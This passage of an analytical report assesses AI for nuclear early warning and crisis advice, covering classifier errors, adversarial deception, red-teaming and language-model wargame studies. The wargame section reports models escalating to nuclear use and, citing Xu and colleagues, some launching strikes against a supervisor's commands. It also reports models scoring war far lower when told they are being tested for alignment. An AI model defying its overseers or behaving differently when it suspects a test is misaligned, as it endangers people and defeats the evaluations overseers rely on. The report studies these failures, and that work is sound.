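|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small infrared targets (Pang and colleagues) | From synthetic to real images | Missed targets | 1.9% | 9.8% |
| Small infrared targets (Pang and colleagues) | From one real dataset to another | Missed targets | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Drones (Lenhard and colleagues) | Different camera and locations | Missed drones | 54% | 93% |
| Drones (Lenhard and colleagues) | Drone about as warm as its background | Missed drones | 38% | 65% |
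| Radio signals (Imran) | Interference shaped like a real signal | False alarms | 1% | 63% |

The camera alone can greatly affect how well a detector works. For the flights in the third row, the detector missed 93 percent of the drones in one camera's images and 60 percent in images from a second camera, which filmed from another viewpoint. On a further set of images showing heat in artificial colours, it missed 99.9 percent. In another test, a detector lost a drone when the camera's contrast shifted abruptly, although the drone was still visible.

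A change of conditions can also do little harm, or even help. All 14 of Pang's detectors did better on the second real dataset than on the one they were trained on. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested software that distinguishes earthquakes, explosions and surface events. The two best networks were only slightly less accurate on routine recordings than on a carefully selected test set. Their confidence also dropped sharply for weak or distant signals, which warns the user.

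Better methods also help. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third. On one dataset, their method more than halved the area that an existing detector wrongly marked as targets and reduced the share of targets it missed from 13 to 10 percent. Results still depended heavily on the dataset. Another version of their method missed about 1 percent of the targets in one dataset and 15 percent in another.

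None of these percentages is an estimate for missile warning. An ICBM's exhaust is far hotter than a drone, and a warning satellite can follow it over time, whereas the detectors in Lenhard's study used single images. Lenhard and colleagues also blame some of the failures on undocumented processing in public datasets, but a military knows how its own sensors process data.

But the tests do show that an error rate on familiar data is a poor predictor of the error rate on unfamiliar data, and may not even indicate whether the rate will rise or fall. A bigger network may not solve this. In Lenhard and colleagues' tests, the choice of training data mattered more than the network's design or size, although the largest network had only 44 million weights, which is small by current standards.

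An assessor should ask for results from sensors, seasons and places that the developers kept out of training, with the rates of missed attacks and false alarms for each. Even a long list of test conditions would cover only those that somebody thought of and could record. A war might bring several new conditions at once, such as a damaged satellite and an unfamiliar missile.

### Deliberate deception

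Unlike natural causes of error, an enemy would look for a classifier's weak points. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that attackers could craft inputs that a neural network would misidentify with high confidence, or tamper with the data that developers train it on. They knew of no full solution to the problem of crafted inputs. Their warning was about neural networks in general. Fooling a warning satellite would be harder than altering an image file, because the enemy would have to produce a convincing heat source or get into the data link.

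The interference in the table's last row was accidental, but it exposed the kind of weakness an enemy would want to find. Imran tried five types of interference, and the network rejected four of them about as reliably as it rejected empty recordings. The fifth, a faint and steeply slanting line, set off a false alarm 63 percent of the time. Astronomers recognise interference by pointing the telescope away from the star to see whether the signal is still there, but the network did not receive recordings made away from the star, so it had no way to recognise the line as interference.

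Imran then added a check that used them. False alarms from this interference fell from 63 percent to under 1 percent, but across all the tests the check also discarded almost 99 percent of the genuine detections. A developer who reported only the false alarms could have presented this as a great success. A filter that removes decoys might also remove missiles, so any fix for a deceived classifier needs to be tested for lost detections as well as false alarms.

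Developers usually test for deception with a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to fool the system, ideally with full knowledge of how it works. If the red team fails, the developers know only that it did not find a weakness in the time it had. A real enemy might have years, and could wait for the moment when a single error would do the most damage. Shanahan warns that the effects of manipulation could spread between connected systems, so the red team should also attack the systems that supply the classifier's data.

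### Explanations and confidence scores

When a classifier raises an alarm, the warning team will want to know why. Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that everything a network has learned is in its weights, which people generally cannot translate into rules they understand.

A heat map can mark the parts of an image that most influence the network's score. Imran made these maps for twelve false alarms and twelve correct detections with similar scores. In both groups, the network had responded to the line in the image. Erasing the six most influential regions removed most of the rise in the score that the line had caused, while erasing random regions removed almost none. Erasing only the three most influential regions had too small an effect to meet the standard Imran had set in advance. The maps therefore seem to have shown what the network responded to, but they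 looked much the same for false alarms and correct detections.

Heat maps can still reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong thing. For example, some of Lenhard and colleagues' false detections came from text that the camera had printed on the image. But a sensible-looking map is no evidence that a particular alarm is real.

A simpler remedy is to show on the screen what the sensor measured. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Petrov's screen displayed "missile strike" when the satellite had only detected a flash. The word "flash" would have encouraged less automatic trust, but Petrov would have had to spend time interpreting it.

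A confidence score can mislead in the same way as a dramatic label. Imran's twelve false alarms averaged a score of 0.71, and the twelve correct detections averaged 0.70. Someone who read these scores as probabilities would have believed both groups about equally.

Developers can test calibration by sorting alerts into bands by score and finding what share of each band were launches. If the scores are higher or lower than those shares, developers can adjust them to match. But the adjusted scores are accurate only if the conditions, and the mix of launches and harmless alerts, are like those in the test. Very high scores are also hard to check. A score of 99.9 percent should be wrong for one alert in 1,000, so developers would need several thousand alerts with that score to tell whether it was accurate.

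### What a clean record proves

A classifier that has worked for years without a false alarm could still have too high a false-alarm rate, and a short calculation shows how much too high it could be.

If the chance of a failure in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. With any higher failure rate, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in 20.

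1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a classifier has judged 1,000 harmless alerts without a false alarm, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. At ten harmless alerts a day, that rate would mean about 11 false alarms a year. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would require three million harmless alerts without a false alarm, which would take more than 800 years at ten a day.

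Counting in years gives equally modest results. After ten years without a false alarm, the exact upper bound on the chance of one is 26 percent a year, or about one false alarm every four years. It would take about 300 years without a false alarm to show that they happen less than once a century.

The rule applies to missed attacks too. If a classifier detects all 30 launches in a test, its miss rate could still be almost 10 percent. The 2 percent figure given earlier for the 147 American warning conferences comes from the same rule (3/147).

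Developers can increase n by replaying old recordings, but only if the recordings are independent. One of Lenhard and colleagues' test sets contains 70,214 images from just 60 video sequences. Neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical, so it is safer to count each sequence as one trial. If a detector made no mistakes on this set, the rule would then give an upper bound of 5 percent, compared with 0.004 percent if every image counted as a trial. Similarly, a hundred alerts from the same week of solar glare may amount to little more than one trial.

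The rule also assumes that future alerts will resemble past ones, so it puts no upper bound on the failure rate under new conditions or deliberate deception. A software update restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different classifier.

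## Measuring language models that advise

When researchers ask a language model whether a country in a crisis should threaten a nuclear strike, they cannot look up the right answer, as developers can when they test whether a system recognizes alerts that came from missiles. They therefore record what the model chooses and how easily its choice changes.

In most of their tests, a model picks an action for a country, whereas the crisis adviser would summarise reports and write an unranked list of options for a leader's advisers. The tests are still relevant because a model that readily picks nuclear threats might also describe them more favourably in a list, but none of the tests measured this.

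### The first crisis games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reported one of the early tests in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Copies of a language model led eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused the game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They explain that each country chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 points for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the original test, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

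One of the five, GPT-4-Base, escalated more than the others. It was also the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This suggests that RLHF restrains models, but the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

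Unlike the other studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

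This remains the most direct evidence on how models compare with experts in a crisis, but the game offered no nuclear options and the models date from 2024 or earlier. A more aggressive choice is also not necessarily a worse one, since a firm response sometimes prevents a war and the experts' choices were not necessarily correct.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, ran a much more detailed game for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

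On each turn, a model chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000 but showed the model only their descriptions.

| Part of the ladder | Actions | Scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdraw troops, make a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | Pull all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
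| Pressure without nuclear weapons | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protest, impose sanctions, fight an all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Say that nuclear weapons are under consideration, hit one military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Make several tactical strikes, threaten major cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centres |

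A turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.
4. The program revealed both actions at once. The side that had gone higher up the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap.

Because the moves were simultaneous, each model had to predict its rival's move instead of reacting to it. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving that action one to three rungs higher. The program told only that model that the escalation was accidental. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games.

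A side won outright by building up a large enough lead in territory. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when the game ended won.

### Threats, nuclear use and accidents

The table shows how far each model went in its 14 games, and how often it beat the other two models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
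| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats of strategic attack (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Nuclear threats were nearly universal, but all-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but two of its games ended that way by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program escalated both to strategic war. Those choices were already extreme, but someone who counted only the outcomes would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 was the most likely of the three models to choose all-out war.

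Claude played 14 games without a strategic nuclear war, but by the method used earlier for classifiers, that result is still compatible with a rate of up to 19 percent per game.

Payne also reports that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. This may be slightly too high, because the count seems to include every action that scored 450 or more, and the actions at 850 and 950 are threats and preparations, not strikes. King's College London's announcement of the study said that the models *threatened* nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. That is accurate, since Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, but it leaves out how often the models went further.

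The threats seldom worked. Payne could observe the rival's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, and the rival de-escalated after only 25 percent of them.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the start, which they did 45 times, about 7 percent of all choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation.

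The forecasts may be the most useful part of the tournament for judging an adviser, because each could be checked against what the rival did. Crisis summaries often have to include such forecasts. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's actual action 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. More worryingly, 6 percent of Claude's forecasts, 8 percent of Gemini's and 11 percent of GPT-5.2's underestimated the rival's action by 200 points or more. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort from GPT-5.2, which instead chose several nuclear strikes. The rivals were other models, however, so these figures may not apply to forecasts about human leaders.

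### What the rules rewarded

A simpler explanation for the missing concessions is that the rules punished them. A side that chose a lower action than its rival lost territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. A real leader might give up a border district to save a capital, but a player in this game had no cities or citizens to save, only a score and an army that wore down in combat.

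Payne also came close to asking for a nuclear strike in some of the prompts. In the first-strike scenario, each model read that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." The scenario about a threatened regime mentioned the nuclear taboo, then added that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne also gave one of the two leaders a reputation for unpredictable and dramatic behaviour. Gemini called its unpredictability a "strategic asset" while playing that leader, which may simply reflect the role it was assigned.

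Payne answers this objection by pointing out that the three models received the same prompts and behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This is good evidence that the rules did not force the models to escalate and that the models have different tendencies. It doesn't show how often any of them would choose nuclear weapons under rules that counted deaths. League and Dawson (2026) ran another wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, concludes that we don't know what causes AI players to escalate.

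The effect of deadlines is similarly hard to isolate. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time to the other two models, and its median peak was 175, which meant moving tactical weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak was 900. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the two about a first strike and a threatened regime, and Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the scenario cannot be fully separated.

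These deadlines also differed from the time pressure on a president because they did not reduce the time the models had to think. Unlike a real war, the game had a fixed last turn that the models could take into account, and a strike on that turn could win the game with no chance of retaliation.

Even so, GPT-5.2's change of behaviour shows that assessors can misjudge a model if they test it under only one set of conditions. Anyone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne suspects that RLHF made it reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

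No humans played the tournament's scenarios, so the newsletter Import AI (2026) had no basis for its claim that the models used nuclear weapons "more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios". Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but the leaders in that history faced real destruction. People who had to win Payne's game might also have escalated, as most volunteers launched missiles in Weiner and Kütt's simulation. The tournament therefore shows how the three models differed from one another, but not whether a staff officer would have done better.

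### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, replaced the long game with many short questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. The other 75 are about arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences to them. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected 380,560 responses.

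In an escalation scenario, a model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

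GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of Payne's games. The two studies' numbers are not directly comparable, because one is based on games with many turns and the other on single answers. But the benchmark did not reward a model for going further than its rival, which may partly explain why nuclear use was so rare in the benchmark.

A model's record on escalation did not reliably predict its answers on other subjects. Nearly every answer from every model opposed building nuclear weapons. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven, so a government that wanted advice on an arms control treaty would learn little from a test of crisis behaviour.

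The fixed options make the answers easy to count but leave out much of what an adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. When the researchers repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 of the arms control answers, the models proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Most of the alternatives they gave across both topics resembled one of the original options with something added.

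This is a serious gap for the crisis adviser, because a test that lists "no escalation" as an option in every question cannot show whether a model would have suggested waiting on its own.

### Asking the same question five times

A model's five answers to an escalation prompt were all the same only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, which may matter more than a split between threatening conventional force and using it.

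| Model | All five answers agree | Answers include both nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Full agreement is a strict measure. A model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time has only a 44 percent chance of giving it five times in a row (0.85 to the fifth power). The overall result of 43 percent could therefore come from models that usually repeat their answers. In practice, the models probably answered some prompts consistently and others almost at random.

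Jensen and colleagues deliberately introduced some of the variation by shuffling the options on every run and setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1. A lower temperature would probably have made the answers more alike, but consistent answers can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

A leader's advisers would normally see a single brief and could not tell that a second run of the model might have recommended something else. In 78 percent of the cases where DeepSeek chose a nuclear option, it gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt on another run. An adviser who saw one of these nuclear answers might mistake a nearly random result for a considered judgment. A simple precaution would be to run the model several times and show the advisers where the results differ.

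Nobody has asked staff officers each of the 76 questions five times, so we don't know whether they would answer more consistently than language models do. Officers would remember their earlier answers, which would make them look consistent. A fairer comparison would give each question to several officers who had not seen it before and measure how often they agreed with one another.

### Changing the country

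Jensen and colleagues also put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios. The eight models together chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent when advising Pakistan, and 10 percent when advising the United States, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear-armed states.

A model that advises Pakistan to make more nuclear threats is not necessarily biased. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so the advice may accurately reflect its policy. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But repeating a country's well-known policy is less helpful to its leaders, who already know it and want to know whether it suits the crisis they are in.

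The direction of these differences is also hard to predict. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark of general foreign policy, in which seven models behaved most aggressively when they played the United States or Britain.

An informal experiment suggests that newer models' decisions can still depend heavily on which country is on the other side. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Fitoussi did not find the same pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer. The source is a blog post and the scenario is a single conventional strike, but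 the gap is far too large to be chance, and an assessor could repeat the check in an afternoon by swapping the country names in a prompt.

### Changing the wording or the language

In the benchmark, adding sentences to the scenario had smaller effects than the choice of country. When the scenario said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the rate of nuclear options rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

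Language had a much larger effect on some models. Touchent (2026) tested nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese*. The model advises a country that has armed its nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest over a resource. The country's opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, so launching guarantees victory. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

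| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning easily | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning easily | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning easily | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The percentages are launch rates. All three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese. The other five models launched most of the time in every language, even when they had already won.

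To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and that models learn this from their training data. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the models' reasoning almost never mentioned Hiroshima. The whole experiment also calls for caution, because merely adding an instruction to reason in English raised Claude's launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

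Despite its title, the study is a poor argument for using Japanese as a safeguard. Gemini's launch rate nearly doubled in French and Portuguese, so changing the language can also reduce restraint. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore show how models play a game in which killing a whole population carries no penalty. The practical lesson is to test a model in the language its users will work in.

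### Turning escalation down

Users can also look for small changes that make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested several on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in Rivera and colleagues' game. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduced the model's average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to write down thoughts on how to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57 percent, and nuclear actions, which had been rare, disappeared. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

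Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that the 2024 results were not a fixed property of the technology and that careless prompting caused some of the escalation. But they tested only one model from one peaceful starting point, with ten runs per setting.

They also acknowledge that they measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims, so an adviser that always recommended surrender would score very well. They reduced errors that resemble a warning system's false alarms but did not check for errors that resemble missed attacks. A model instructed to look for ways to de-escalate might play down a real threat in its summary, so an assessor would also need to test the calmer version for omissions.

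### New models and visible tests

Developers have released newer models than those tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues. No one seems to have published a rerun of Payne's tournament on them. The old percentages therefore help little in judging a model that a government might buy now, but researchers can run the tests again.

The closest thing to an update is *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a "full-scale war". The 32 scenarios varied in chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half the runs, the prompt began with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

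That sentence lowered the average score from 21 to 7. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 27 to almost zero. The models' apparent priorities changed too. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on the answers of 12 models when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths.

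The sentence mentions human values, so a model might treat it as an instruction to be humane, without trying to impress a tester. Chupilkin notes that the experiment cannot separate these two explanations and does not establish deception. A model may also suspect a test that nobody has announced. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reported that a recent model often considered that it might be in an evaluation.

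Invented countries called Alpha and Beta are an obvious sign of a test, and a model that behaves well when it detects a test could behave differently in a real crisis. A model could also mistake a real crisis for a game and recommend moves that it would otherwise avoid. Testers can make their material more realistic and compare results with and without hints of a test, but they cannot test a model in a real nuclear crisis beforehand.

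### A test with right answers

Jensen and colleagues left out an answer key because even experts disagree about what a country should do in a nuclear crisis. They also had no human answers for comparison. Their benchmark therefore measures the models' tendencies. It can show that GLM recommends nuclear threats more often than ERNIE, but not which gives better advice.

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) sensibly argues that a wargame can reveal a model's failures, but that doing well in one does not show the model is safe to use. To show that, Matlin calls for an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

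Part of the crisis adviser's work does have right answers, though, so testers could score it. They could plant known facts in a file of invented intelligence reports, such as a rumour of a missile deployment that a later report withdraws, or a real deployment that only one report mentions. The model and a group of staff officers would each write the two-page brief from the same file within the same hour. Judges who did not know who had written which brief would count the threats in each that the file does not support and the supported threats that each leaves out, which would give the two error rates from the specification.

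The list of options has no such key, but judges could still count the options that the forces in the file cannot carry out, and check whether the list includes waiting. To find the instabilities described above, the testers would repeat the exercise with other country names, in the users' working language, with and without a deadline, and after every model update.

The number of officers would probably limit the precision of the comparison. A model can write hundreds of briefs overnight, but each officer can be tested on a given file only once. If 20 officers each wrote a brief and none left out the planted threat, their true omission rate could still be as high as 14 percent. A model that left it out in 5 percent of its briefs might be better or worse than the officers, and the testers would need more officers to find out.

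## Testing people and machines together

A good warning team and a good classifier can perform badly together, because the result depends on what the team does when the two disagree. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did several tasks with advice from an AI. The design and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks below, but the results were very different.

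| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The advice helped people in both tasks. But with the hotel reviews, they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

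It also matters whether people and machines make mistakes on the same alerts. Suppose a team and a classifier judge the same 1,000 alerts and each get 900 right.

| | Mistakes on different alerts | Mistakes on the same alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 900 |
| Only one right | 200 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Joint score if the team always picks the right side in a disagreement | 1,000 | 900 |
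| Joint score if it always picks the wrong side | 800 | 900 |

If a team and a classifier each score 90 percent alone, their joint score could be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent. The mathematical model in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes two factors that affect the joint score: how strongly the errors correlate, and how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right. Tests of the team or the classifier alone measure neither factor.

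### Four outcomes

Each piece of advice can be right or wrong, and people can follow or reject it.

| | People follow the advice | People reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Trusting a classifier too much or too little can cause either a missed attack or a false alarm. A team that accepts a wrong label will miss an attack if the classifier has labelled a real launch harmless, and raise a false alarm if it has labelled sunlight a launch. A team that is averse to the classifier can make the same two errors by rejecting correct labels.

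The table leaves out cases where the machine gives no advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them. A team that stopped looking at the original data might make many errors of omission, and a test that only included cases where the classifier raised an alert would miss them.

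Suppose that an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and that people reject a share *w* of its wrong advice and a share *r* of its right advice. If there are only two possible answers, the joint error rate is:

e × (1 − w) + (1 − e) × r

People improve on the AI alone only if they remove more errors than they add, so e × w must be greater than (1 − e) × r. The table shows what this requires of a team that catches half of the AI's mistakes.

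| AI's error rate | Share of right advice the team can reject before it makes the result worse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

As an AI becomes more accurate, its human checkers must reject less of its correct advice if they are to reduce total errors. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a team that catches half its mistakes but also rejects 1 in 100 pieces of correct advice raises the total error rate about tenfold. An assessor should do this calculation separately for launches and for harmless alerts, because errors in the two cases have different consequences.

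### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

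The official record does not support that version. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was still a matter for human judgment. AEGIS tracked the plane and displayed the data, but it did not identify the plane as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

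The crew themselves identified the plane as an F-14 fighter. An operator queried its transponder, the device that answers identification signals, and received a military code that Iranian F-14s were using. But the operator had left the equipment aimed at the airfield the plane had taken off from, so the code may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

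The crew did get the altitude wrong, despite having correct data. The plane was climbing, but when it was 12 to 15 nautical miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. Three others supported this, although perhaps not independently. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first report, the captain decided to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the chief investigator concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

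The *Vincennes* is therefore a better example of people misreading a machine than of people distrusting it. The crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and had less than five minutes to decide about a plane that did not answer their calls. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* states that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. If so, testing the equipment with that other crew would have shown no sign of the problem.

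It is less clear that the misreading caused the shootdown. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone led the captain to fire, because the plane would still have been an unidentified aircraft approaching from a military airfield. Crowe was a Navy officer defending another Navy officer, but his point is reasonable. The captain had several reasons to fear an attack, and a correct altitude reading would have removed only one of them.

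### Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* identifies one as an American fighter and the other as a British one. In both cases, the system had classified the aircraft as an attacking missile.

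The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The software therefore had to identify a huge number of friendly aircraft correctly for every real missile.

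Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. That would have satisfied a "human in the loop" rule. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

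Patriot is the standard example of automation bias, mostly with good reason, though the term fits only if these operators could have known the software was wrong, which is uncertain. The electronic system for telling friends from enemies performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The Defense Science Board also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and even to its own headquarters. More sceptical operators might have hesitated, but would still have had little evidence to check the software against.

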